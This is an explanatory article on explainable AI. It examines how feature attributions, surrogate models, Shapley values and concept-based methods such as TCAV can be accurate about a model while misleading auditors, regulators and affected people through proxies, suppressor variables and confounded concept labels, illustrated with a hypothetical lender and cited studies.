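# Explanations that are accurate about an AI model but misleading about its reasons, and their effect on oversight

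## How an explanation can be accurate about a model and still mislead

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research that develops ways to tell people why a model produced its outputs. Banks, hospitals, courts and employers rely on models that learn patterns from past records, and many of these models are too complex for anyone to understand by reading them. An explanation is a statement, made by a method or a person, of which factors led a model to its outputs. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it is accurate about the model, and they have several tests for this. An explanation can pass a test and still mislead, because a factor it includes may owe its role to a correlation with another factor that it leaves out. An explanation that credits such a factor is a confounded explanation.

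A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants, 500 women and 500 men. Its model refuses the 200 women who attended a women's college and accepts everyone else. The explanation "Refused because of college attended" is then true of every refusal, but it omits that the model accepts only 60% of the women and all of the men. Changing only the gender on any application would not change the decision, while changing only the college to a coeducational one would get all 200 refused applicants accepted.

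These numbers are hypothetical, but the set-up comes from an experiment in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took real microloan records, added a university field in which women's colleges served as a proxy for gender, and trained a model that was biased against graduates of those colleges. Explanations helped participants notice bias when the model used gender directly, but not when it used the university as a proxy.

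### Which input, and why it carries information

In the example, an intervention shows which input the model responds to. An intervention changes one factor while holding the others fixed, and running it requires only the model. Explaining why that input carries information about whether someone will repay requires facts about the applicants and about how the lender's records were created.

Suppose that at one lender, graduates of the women's college repaid as reliably as other borrowers, but staff were quicker to record a woman's loan as late. At another lender, the college charged high fees, its graduates carried heavy debts, and they did default more often. Both lenders could end up with the same model, and the explanation "college attended" would be equally accurate for both. At the first lender, the college stands in for gender. At the second, it is a sign of debt, though the applicants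 refused because of it are still all women.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that most current methods try to identify the features (inputs, such as income or college) a model uses, but leave open how and why it uses them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes a related distinction between explaining how a model works and explaining how the world works. Readers tend to confuse the two. According to Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, when an explanation leaves out a cause, people may supply the wrong one themselves. For example, someone who reads "college attended" could easily fill in "weak degree".

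### The main kinds of explanation

A feature attribution scores each feature's contribution to a model's output. A global attribution gives each feature one score for the whole model, while a local attribution gives scores for one person's case. An attribution that changed the lender's inputs one at a time would put all the weight on college and none on gender.

A surrogate explanation is a simple model, such as a short list of rules, built to imitate a complex one. It is usually judged by its fidelity. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) defines fidelity as 1 − L(E, B), where E is the surrogate, B is the complex model, and L is their average disagreement over the kinds of cases that occur in the data. If every mismatch counts as one error, fidelity is the share of cases in which the two give the same output. The rule "Refuse graduates of the women's college, accept everyone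 else" has a fidelity of 100% for the lender's model. The rule "Refuse women, accept men" gets the 300 accepted women wrong and has a fidelity of 70%.

A counterfactual explanation gives a change in a person's data that would have changed the decision. For example, a refused applicant might be told that the lender would have accepted them if they had attended another college.

Concept-based explanations suit models whose individual inputs mean little, such as the pixels of a photograph. They score how much a named concept, a property people recognize such as "road" or "female", matters to the model's outputs. The method must first locate the concept among the model's internal values, and that step creates problems of its own.

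All of these can mislead while being accurate in some respect. There are four main ways in which it happens.

### A surrogate that names a feature the model never reads

Suppose the application form also records membership of the college's alumnae association, and the members are exactly the 200 refused women. The rule "refuse members, accept everyone else" agrees with the lender's model on all 1,000 applicants, so its fidelity is perfect. But the model never uses the membership field, so it would still refuse any of these women if her membership were removed from the form.

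Rudin gives the example of models that predict rearrest, most of which depend explicitly on age and criminal history but not explicitly on race. Because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, a surrogate could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule that a person is high-risk because they are black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool that US courts use. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the tool's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history.

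The error can also run the other way and hide something. Replace the lender's model with one that refuses anyone who is both female and a graduate of the women's college. It refuses the same 200 people. A surrogate that mentions only the college still has perfect fidelity, and now it omits gender, which the model does read. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that such pairs exist: a surrogate can match a model on every case while leaving out the prohibited features the model uses. They also give a more general condition. Add together three quantities:

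- the error of the best unrestricted surrogate;
- twice the error of the best model that imitates the original without the prohibited features;
- the extra error of describing that imitation in simple rules which also omit those features.

An unacceptable model has an acceptable-looking surrogate if the total error stays within what a user will tolerate. Intuitively, this happens when the remaining features are enough to reconstruct the prohibited ones. In an experiment on bail decisions, such surrogates raised experts' trust in a model that used race and gender.

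Rudin argues that no surrogate can have perfect fidelity, because it would then equal the original model and make the original redundant. This is right if fidelity covers every conceivable input. But Lakkaraju and Bastani average fidelity over the data, so a surrogate can score perfectly by matching the original on every actual applicant, even if the two differ on applicants who never appear.

Some authors would not call this kind of surrogate faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction, and they distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their account, fidelity is only one test of faithfulness, and using it as a test means assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they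 use the same reasoning process. The alumnae rule violates that assumption. Rudin would call it a summary of predictions, or a trend, rather than an explanation. Of the four cases, this is the only one where the explanation is accurate by the fidelity test alone, and intervening on the named feature is enough to show that it is misleading.

### A true reason that is a proxy

The explanation "Refused because of college attended" holds up under that intervention, because the model uses the college as an input and changing it changes decisions. The explanation misleads because the college is a proxy, a feature that carries information about another feature. In this case the other feature is a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic such as race or gender that the law restricts as a basis for decisions.

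Proxies are hard to avoid. A name on a résumé can reveal gender, and so can a combination of features such as browsing history. For this reason, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) judges that simply deleting the protected attribute from the inputs is ineffective. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites Barocas and Selbst's point that criteria relevant to a sound decision are sometimes also reliable markers of group membership. Withholding those criteria makes the decisions less accurate.

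*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), whose author works at the lender Upstart, proposes judging how strongly a feature reveals gender by its most revealing value instead of its average association. In the example, the model refuses the 200 applicants from the women's college, all of whom are women. Of the other 800 applicants, 300 (37.5%) are women. The correlation between attending the college and being a woman is a moderate 0.5, even though attendance shows that every refused applicant is a woman. An auditor who set a cut-off on the average association could let the feature through.

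Sharma also warns against using one fixed cut-off for all groups. Under a 95% cut-off, a feature counts as a proxy only if one of its values makes membership in the group 95% likely. That value must multiply the odds of membership by 19 for a group that is half the population, but by about 614 for a group that is 3% of it. Sharma therefore fixes the multiplier and lets the cut-off vary with the size of the group.

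The word "proxy" can blur the two questions. Sharma cites a US Federal Reserve definition under which a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its association with the group. The college is a proxy by that standard at the lender with skewed records, but not at the lender whose applicants carried heavy debts. Sharma objects that this ties a feature's status to one prediction task and ignores its overall relationship to the group. The college is a proxy at both lenders under Sharma's own definition. That definition is easier to apply because it needs no repayment data, but it does not distinguish a relevant criterion from a pretext, which Sharma leaves to judgement. Credit scores, for instance, differ between groups, and lenders still use them.

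Even the finding that changing gender alters no decision is weaker than it looks. In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) use explanations that list a minimal set of facts sufficient to guarantee a decision. In their example, a model rates a male applicant a good credit risk, and the explanation lists facts about his age, savings, last loan, marital status and purpose in borrowing, but not his gender. However, he is single and wants to buy a car, and the data contain no single woman borrowing for a car, so the explanation applies only to men even though it never mentions gender.

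They also prove that wherever a proxy exists, one can build two models that agree on every real person, although only one is biased by the usual test of changing the protected attribute. In the college example, one model refuses all graduates of the women's college, and the other refuses only those who are female. Changing applicants' gender alters none of the first model's decisions and 200 of the second's. The models would differ only on a man who attended the women's college, and there is none, so the test's result depends on how a model would treat people who do not exist.

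Versions of the college example have occurred in practice. Fortune (2018), citing Reuters, reported that an experimental Amazon recruitment system, trained on a decade of mostly male résumés, gave lower scores to graduates of two women-only colleges. The student lender Earnest Operations is a closer match. According to the *Assurance of Discontinuance* with which the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office settled its case, Earnest scored refinancing applicants until September 2017 partly on the average loan default rate of their college. The Office alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Earnest denied the allegations and agreed to pay $2.5 million (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

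The Office also alleged that Earnest's refusal notices were sometimes wrong. According to the Office, staff chose reasons from a drop-down menu, and some versions of the menu lacked educational variables that the model used. When the real reason was missing, staff picked another. A complete menu would have corrected this error, but an applicant who received the accurate reason, "default rate of college attended", would still have learned nothing about race.

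### A feature that only cancels noise

Accurate explanations can also make readers suspect a feature without good reason. In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a reading is more informative once the model allows for the patient's age. Age is then a suppressor variable, meaning a feature unrelated to the outcome that improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

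An attribution will give age a score because the model needs some weight on age to subtract the age-related part of the blood pressure reading. The score is accurate in that the model reads age and would give a different output if age changed and blood pressure did not. But a physician who concludes that age is a risk factor for the disease would be wrong. Haufe and colleagues list several of the most popular explanation methods, including Shapley values, LIME and counterfactual explanations, among those that credit suppressors like age. A common way to check an explanation is to delete a supposedly important feature and see whether predictions get worse. This doesn't reveal the problem, because deleting a suppressor does make predictions worse.

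This makes it hard to use attributions to look for discrimination. If a hiring model puts weight on gender, it may be using gender to predict performance, or it may be using it to remove a gender-related distortion from another feature, which makes its output depend less on gender. The attribution alone does not show which. An explanation can also leave out gender when there is a 40-point gap in acceptance, as at the lender.

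### A concept label that covers a second concept

In the last case, the explanation misleads through the name it uses. In a popular concept-based method, the analyst collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images, then records the model's internal values for both at one layer. A simple classifier learns to separate the two sets of values, and the direction that separates them is named the "stripes" direction. The score for a class of images is the share of its images for which a small push along that direction raises the model's output for that class.

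*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) points out that labelling a direction "stripes" assumes the word completely and accurately describes what the direction encodes. If the striped examples tend to be red, the direction may encode both stripes and red. The score would then accurately measure the model's sensitivity to the direction, but a reader who sees only the label "stripes" could mistake it for sensitivity to stripes alone.

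Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, built a case in which the score was wrong about the named concept. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. The network learned to ignore colour. Its prediction stayed the same when they flipped a bar's colour and kept everything else fixed. Yet the concept score for colour was 1.0, the maximum. They propose measuring a concept by intervention, as the average output with the concept present minus the average output with it absent, all else equal. That difference was zero for colour. The intervention is easy with drawn bars but harder with street photographs, where cars and bicycles appear together and someone has to produce a convincing picture with the car taken out.

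The correlation can come from the auditor's choice of images rather than the model's training data. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without any microscope artefact, so it could not have learned to rely on one. They then inserted an artefact into the audit images, raising its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94 across nine audit sets. The score from a linear probe, a standard method for testing whether a concept is readable from the model's internal values, still rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total importance across all the concepts tested.

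Their own method scores each concept given all the others and kept the artefact below 1% in the last two layers of the network. It does this partly by assigning the shared part of overlapping concepts to the strongest contributor. This rule is a sensible way to cut false alarms, but it means that how credit is divided between two closely correlated concepts reflects a convention as well as the model.

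### Who relies on explanations, and for what

The same explanation reaches people who have different decisions to make. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) lists model developers, business owners, decision-makers, affected groups and regulators, each with their own needs. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) derives a similar list from legal requirements, including both the human who oversees a system and the people its decisions affect. Developers mostly want to debug and improve a model. Four other roles matter more for confounded explanations, and three of them are overseers, meaning people who check a model or its decisions.

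An approver decides whether a system should go into use. At the lender, this might be a risk manager, who sees a summary of the model before it has refused anyone. The risk manager may consider "college attended" an ordinary underwriting factor.

An auditor or regulator decides whether the system complies with the law, usually across the whole population of cases. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that auditors and regulators need a degree of formality and accountability that may conflict with the simplicity end-users want. An auditor who checks the model's inputs will find that gender is not one of them, but can still find the gap between 60% and 100% if they also have the applicants' genders.

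The person deciding cases, such as a loan officer, chooses whether to follow the model's advice for one applicant. The danger here is overreliance, which means following that advice when it is wrong. The officer sees one file at a time, and no single file shows that all 200 refusals went to women.

The person affected decides whether to contest the refusal, change something and reapply, or go elsewhere. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) records the questions people ask of a system, including why it did not give a different result and how to get one. "College attended" answers the refused woman's question about why, but it gives her nothing she can change. Without the other applicants' results, she cannot know that a complaint of discrimination might succeed.

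There are three views of what an explanation should do for these people. The first is that it should report what the model responds to, and that why a factor is informative is a separate question. The second, more demanding view is that it must also reflect what predicts the outcome, so that a reader does not mistake a suppressor variable for a sign of disease. The third is that overseers should test outcomes instead of reading reasons, for instance by comparing the acceptance rates of women and men.

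## The view that an explanation should report what the model responds to

On this view, an explanation should report what the model responds to. "Refused because of college attended" is a good explanation of a loan refusal if changing the college changes the decision and changing any other input does not. Readers have to supply facts about the world themselves, such as who attends the college and whether its graduates repay their loans.

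This division of labour has a practical advantage. A regulator who thinks the college is a pretext and a lender who thinks it is a sign of debt can still agree that the model uses it, because anyone who can run the model can check. An explanation that also included facts about the applicants would change whenever the applicants changed, even if the model stayed the same.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a causal argument for this view. They distinguish a person's true features from the values that someone enters into the program. Although a disease that a model predicts may cause the symptoms that the model takes as inputs, causes inside the computer run only from inputs to output. Explaining the output therefore requires no causal theory of medicine or lending, only finding what the output would be if one entered value were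 different.

### Two ways to compute a Shapley value

Janzing and colleagues were taking sides in a dispute over Shapley values, one of the most popular kinds of feature attribution. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Players join the team one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in winnings on joining. A player's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders of joining:

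φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

Here M is the number of players, R runs over the M! orders, S_R is the set of players who joined before player i, and v gives the winnings of any set of players. To explain a prediction, the analyst treats features as players and lets v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The features' values then add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output.

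A model requires a value for every feature, so computing v(S) requires a rule for filling in the features outside S. Attribution by intervention draws their values from the whole population, even if the resulting combination is unrealistic, which gives v(S) = E[f | do(x_S)]. Attribution by conditional expectation draws them only from people who share this person's values on S, which gives v(S) = E[f | x_S].

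Suppose a model has two inputs, x1 and x2, and it outputs x2 and ignores x1. In the population, both inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. For one person, both inputs equal 1, so the model outputs 1, compared with an average output of 0.

| Known features | v(S) by intervention | v(S) by conditional expectation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
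| x1 only | 0 | 0.9 |
| x2 only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With intervention, x1 adds nothing in either order, so its Shapley value is 0 and x2's is 1. With conditional expectation, x1 adds 0.9 if it is added first, because people with x1 = 1 have an average x2 of 0.9, and nothing if it is added second. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.45, even though the model never uses x1. The remaining 0.55 goes to x2.

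Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show the same effect in health records from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. When they added body mass index to the list of features to explain, the conditional expectation method gave it credit and reduced the other features' shares, while the interventional method gave it none.

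Janzing and colleagues argue that such cases rule out conditional expectation, because a feature that the model ignores should score zero. The designers of SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values, called for conditional expectation in their theory, but they used intervention as an approximation because it is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the theory was wrong and intervention is the right method, and they wanted to stop others from changing the software to match the theory.

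Intervention has its own weakness because it runs the model on cases that cannot exist, such as a man who attended a women's college, and the model's behaviour on them may have little to do with how it treats real people. A dishonest developer can also exploit this difference. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, cite an attack in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its dependence on undesirable features for realistic ones.

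Chen and colleagues argue that the choice of attribution method depends on the purpose. They call attribution by intervention "true to the model" and say it suits a refused loan applicant who wants to know what drives the lender's decision. To test this, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the LendingClub platform, ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value, and reset up to ten features to the population average in order of rank. Predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking by intervention. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's Shapley value by intervention is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much resetting the feature changes the prediction.

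Chen and colleagues call attribution by conditional expectation "true to the data" and prefer it when the model is only a means of learning about the world. They took gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a sparse model, which tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group and drop the others. Conditional expectation recovered more of the 40 genes than intervention did, because it gave some credit to genes the model had dropped.

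However, they got similar results by intervention after switching to a model that spreads weight over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the main computation for conditional expectation took six hours. This supports using intervention even in science, because a researcher who wants to learn about the world can build a model suited to that purpose and still explain it by what it responds to.

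*Causal Shapley Values*, also from 2020, offers a third version, which depends on how the features came to be correlated. If x1 and x2 in the example share a common cause, x1 gets 0, as it does under intervention. If x1 causes x2, x1 gets 0.45, because changing x1 in the world would also change x2. The distinction is sensible, but it requires a causal diagram of the world, which Janzing and colleagues wanted to do without. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice of version a source of controversy.

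### How a score for cars picks up roads

With tabular data, the analyst at least knows what each input is. A concept such as "car" has no box on a form, and the method has to find it among the network's internal values before it can score it. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, is the method behind the earlier example of stripes. For cars, a linear classifier learns to separate the activations (internal values) of car images from those of random images, and a few dozen images can be enough. The concept activation vector v is at right angles to the classifier's boundary and points towards the car side. For each image x in the class under study, the analyst then computes

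S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where a(x) is the image's activations and h is the output for the class as a function of them. S(x) is the rate at which the output rises as the activations move along v, and the TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which it is above zero.

The error arises when the classifier learns to separate the two sets of images. Most photographs of cars also show roads, and most random photographs do not, so the classifier also uses road activations. Suppose one of the model's internal values rises with cars and another with roads, and its output for "street" depends only on the road value. The car vector will point mostly towards cars and partly towards roads. A small step along it raises the road value, which raises the "street" output for every image. The score for cars is then 1.0, although painting out every car would not change the output. Because the score counts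 only the sign of S(x), a slight tilt towards roads raises it as much as a large one.

Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless vectors by retraining the vector, typically 500 times, against different random images. They keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test filters out vectors that reflect only chance, but not a vector that mixes cars and roads, because that mixture comes out much the same every time.

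They knew that vectors carry other associations. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first, and they recommended such sorting as a way to reveal biases in the example images. They also described a variant that trains one concept against another instead of against random images. An analyst could use pictures of empty roads as the counterexamples, but only if they already suspected the roads.

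### Adding and removing the concept

The causal concept effect, which Goyal and colleagues used to show that colour made no difference in the bar experiment, avoids the vector altogether. In symbols, it is

E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)]

where E is an average over images and "do" means that someone adds or removes the concept and changes nothing else. The same expression without the "do" compares images that happen to contain the concept with images that happen not to, and so takes in whatever else differs between them.

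With drawn bars, one can compute the effect exactly by recolouring each bar. For photographs, Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model that produces images from a random code, a class label and a concept label. They kept the code and class fixed, switched the concept, and averaged the difference in the classifier's output over many pairs of images. To check these estimates, they needed photographs for which the effect was known, so they pasted a cut-out object into pictures of bathrooms and showers at rates they chose.

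| What they varied | Share of each class with the concept | True effect | Estimated effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Colour of bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Object in room | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Object in room | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Object in room | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The damaging result for TCAV is that it scored a colour with no effect higher (0.76) than an object with some effect (0.72). A TCAV score of 0.94 beside an effect of 0.33 is not an error in itself, because the two measures have different scales. TCAV also ranked the three room classifiers correctly.

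The estimates were good in these tests, but the generative model learns from the same skewed images as the classifier. It may add a car along with a bicycle, so that the intervention changes two things at once. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that the class itself shows a large effect and that a dummy concept, which appears at random, shows almost none. They say that passing both checks does not prove an estimate correct. A second version of their method, which starts from real images and can therefore explain particular cases, did worse, estimating the effect in the bar experiment at 0.30 when the true value was 0.58.

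The definition also assumes that one concept can be changed without changing any other, which is false when two concepts exclude each other. The celebrity photographs had no true effect to compare with, so a second image generator served as the standard. Agreement between two generators is weaker evidence than the results from the pasted objects.

### Using the class to clean up the concept labels

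Errors can also enter a concept when people label the images, before any explanation is produced. *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) studies concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of concepts from an image and then predict the class from those concepts. The predicted concepts serve as the explanation, but an unrecorded factor, such as the light, may affect both the image and the concept labels. In one photograph of a pelagic cormorant, the colour of the scene and its reflections led an annotator to mark the bird's back as definitely green. A network trained on such labels may predict a green back in response to green light.

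Their remedy comes from economics, where researchers use an "instrumental variable" to get around a hidden factor. The instrument must be related to the cause under study and unrelated to the hidden factor. Bahadori and Heckerman use the class, here the species of bird, and proceed in two stages:

1. They replace each image's concept labels with the averages for its species. For a green back in pelagic cormorants, the average is 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.
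2. They train a network to predict these averages from the images, and then train a second model to predict the species from the predicted concepts.

Let the label be c = g(y) + h(u) + ε, where y is the species, u is the hidden factor and ε is noise. If u and ε are independent of y, then E[c | y] = g(y) + a constant, and the hidden factor drops out.

That independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Cormorants live near water and woodpeckers do not, so the background differs by species. Averaging over all cormorants therefore keeps any error that water causes in most of their pictures. The method also assumes that the hidden factor simply adds to the label, and that causes run from species to concepts to image. If two concepts always occur together in a class, averaging within that class cannot separate them.

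On synthetic data that met the assumptions, the cleaned concepts were closer to the true ones, and collecting more data did not fix the ordinary method. On 11,788 bird photographs, the model's five best guesses included the right species 49.3% of the time, up from 39.5%. This shows that species averages make better training targets, but it is only indirect evidence about the explanations, because the photographs came with no true concepts to compare against. The method also produces a new model with cleaner concepts, so it is of limited use to an auditor who has to explain a model already in use.

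### Do concept labels name the right thing?

By 2022 there was good evidence that the choice of images could determine the explanation. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained one scene classifier using two collections of labelled images. Of 123 internal units, 60 got very different names from the two collections. One unit was named "pool table" using one collection and "horse" using the other. For 32 concepts they also trained a TCAV vector on each collection. Both vectors usually detected their concept well, but on average they were almost at right angles.

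A longer list of concepts can make an explanation worse. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, analysed a simple case in which only one concept on the list matters. They proved that the chance of a standard estimator ranking that concept first falls exponentially as irrelevant concepts are added to the list.

Both the problem and the basic method persist in newer work. *ConEx* (2026) builds concept vectors even more simply, by subtracting the average activations for images of other concepts from the average for images of the named one. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) found that in celebrity photographs, the vectors for "beard" and "necktie" point in similar directions because beards and neckties both mostly appear on men. This overlap can also cause unintended changes when engineers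 add such vectors to a model's activations to change its output. For example, adding "necktie" to a generated face can also add a moustache.

Erogullari and colleagues trained all the vectors together, with a penalty for any two that were not at right angles. The vectors ended up almost perfectly perpendicular and still detected their concepts nearly as well. But too strong a penalty produces directions that are perpendicular and meaningless. Also, a network may actually use one direction for both beards and neckties, in which case two perpendicular vectors describe it less accurately than two overlapping ones.

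Another precaution is to choose the examples more carefully. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), a vector for an unwanted concept usually needs training images that all come from one class. Otherwise the vector can mix the unwanted concept with concepts that legitimately matter. Using a single class helps with concepts that differ between classes, but not with two concepts that occur together within a class.

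Rane and colleagues ran the most thorough recent test. In their skin-cancer experiment, a standard probe assigned importance to an artefact that was absent from the model's training data. They also ran simulations in which they knew which concepts were relevant. When they raised the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant ones rose 8- to 12-fold. With their own method, which scores each concept given all the others, it rose by at most a fifth.

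Rane and colleagues also tested their method where the correct explanation was not known in advance, on a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe indicated that the network used sex, body mass index and several other health-related concepts, while their method indicated mainly sex. To check, they retrained the network on people among whom sex and drinking were uncorrelated. Accuracy fell to 53.3%, so most of the network's advantage over guessing had come from signs of sex in the scans. They recommend a similar follow-up test whenever their method flags a concept, because the method only observes the network and does not intervene on it.

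Building the concepts into the model does not remove the problem either. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes "concept leakage", in which a bottleneck model packs extra information into its concept values. It also cites an experiment in which such models kept reporting concepts after researchers masked the part of the image that showed them. The models must have inferred those concepts from other features that usually appear with them.

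Other methods use an algorithm to discover the concepts instead of relying on a fixed list of names. Kumar and Ahuja tested seven of these methods on vision models. They multiplied each concept by its stated importance, added up the results and compared the total with the model's full output. None of the methods was faithful by this test. The best on object recognition was a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Its top choice matched the model's 99.2% of the time, but on average about 20% of its probability was assigned to different objects from the model's. Kumar and Ahuja count this as a significant error, and they warn that matching top choices can hide severe errors in the rest of the output. They also showed that an earlier measure gave a perfect score to explanations with random importances. Their test covers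 only the last layer, and it checks whether the concepts add up to the output, not whether a person would name them correctly.

Researchers also use sparse autoencoders on large language models, naming a direction after what its most strongly activating texts have in common. All the tests above used images or brain scans, so they do not show how often such names are wrong, but the same confusion could easily arise. If those texts are all contracts in formal English, "legal" and "formal" describe them equally well. To choose between the names, researchers would need informal texts about law and formal texts about something else, much as separating colour from orientation required recoloured bars.

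### Why intervention clears gender

Intervention therefore corrects confounded explanations that name a feature or concept the model does not respond to. It would expose an explanation that wrongly names "car" or "body mass index". It does not help when the named factor is a proxy, because the model does respond to it.

Shapley values show the limit in the college example. The model refuses 20% of all applicants, so if a refusal counts as 1, a refused woman's result is 0.80 above the average, and the Shapley values divide that 0.80 between her gender and her college. The table also shows the second model from the earlier comparison, which refuses graduates of the women's college only if they are female.

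| Model and method | Credit to gender | Credit to college |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's model, by intervention | 0 | 0.80 |
| Lender's model, by conditional expectation | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Second model, by intervention | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Second model, by conditional expectation | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Intervention shows that only the second model uses gender directly, but it relies on hypothetical men who attended the women's college. It also gives gender no credit in the lender's model, which refuses 40% of women and no men. Conditional expectation captures the link with gender but does not distinguish the two models. Chen and colleagues say it can help detect a model that depends implicitly on a sensitive feature its developers left out, but that simpler methods, such as checking which inputs correlate with that feature, can do the same.

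Explanations based on concepts have the same limit. To measure the effect of "male" on a classifier that recognizes doctors, Goyal and colleagues would ideally replace each male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and the same position. If the classifier relies on a surgical cap, and mostly men wear one in the photographs, the measured effect of gender is zero, even though the classifier will miss more of the women than of the men.

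A defender of this view can reply that the explanation correctly names the college or the cap, and that a reader who knows who attends the college or wears the cap can infer which group it stands in for. This is a fair defence of the explanation as a report about the model, but oversight also depends on readers having that knowledge and thinking to use it. In the microloan experiment, explanations did not help participants notice the bias when the university stood in for gender.

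## The view that an explanation must also track what predicts the outcome

Haufe and colleagues think an explanation must cover more than what the model responds to. They argue that doctors who read that a feature was important for a diagnosis will assume it is related to the disease. If it isn't, the explanation misleads them, even if it is accurate about the model. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) state this belief about readers in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* but did not test it. Developers of explanation methods seem to share the belief. The paper that introduced LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around one case, describes a doctor who sees "sneeze" and "headache" highlighted for a flu prediction and uses them to decide whether to trust the prediction.

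### How an unrelated feature gets a large weight

The standard example has an outcome z, a disturbance d that is independent of z, and two features, x1 = z + d and x2 = d. The best model is x1 − x2, because d cancels and leaves z. So x2 gets a weight of −1 although it has no relation to the outcome.

The earlier example of blood pressure and age works this way. Let z be 1 for an ill patient and −1 for a healthy one, and let d be −2 for the young, 0 for the middle-aged and 2 for the old. Let x1 be blood pressure and x2 be age, each measured as a distance from its average. The six combinations of health and age group are equally common.

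| Patient | Blood pressure (x1) | Age (x2) | Model's output (x1 − x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, ill | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Middle-aged, ill | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Old, ill | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Young, healthy | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Middle-aged, healthy | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Old, healthy | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Half of each age group is ill, so age alone is useless for diagnosis. Blood pressure alone determines the diagnosis only when the reading is 3 or −3, and a doctor who had to guess in the other cases would be right 67% of the time overall. With both features, the model is always right.

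An expert who saw the weights 1 and −1 would infer that age matters as much as blood pressure and that growing older protects against the disease. The explanation for the young, ill patient is even more misleading. The patient's interventional Shapley values, each a weight times the feature's distance from its average, are −1 for blood pressure and +2 for age. The sign of illness is the patient's blood pressure of −1, which is high for a young person, but the Shapley values make it look as if the patient is ill because of their youth and in spite of their blood pressure.

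An expert who already knows that age is irrelevant can make the opposite mistake. Wilming and colleagues warn that a doctor may see a feature they know is irrelevant highlighted and dismiss a good model as untrustworthy.

### The association requirement

Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should highlight a feature only if the feature has a statistical association with the outcome. In symbols, for a feature xⱼ and an outcome y:

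xⱼ has significant non-zero importance ⇒ xⱼ and y are not independent

This requirement applies only to the features a method highlights. The method may leave out features that are associated with the outcome, for instance because the model ignores them, but it is not allowed to highlight age in the example.

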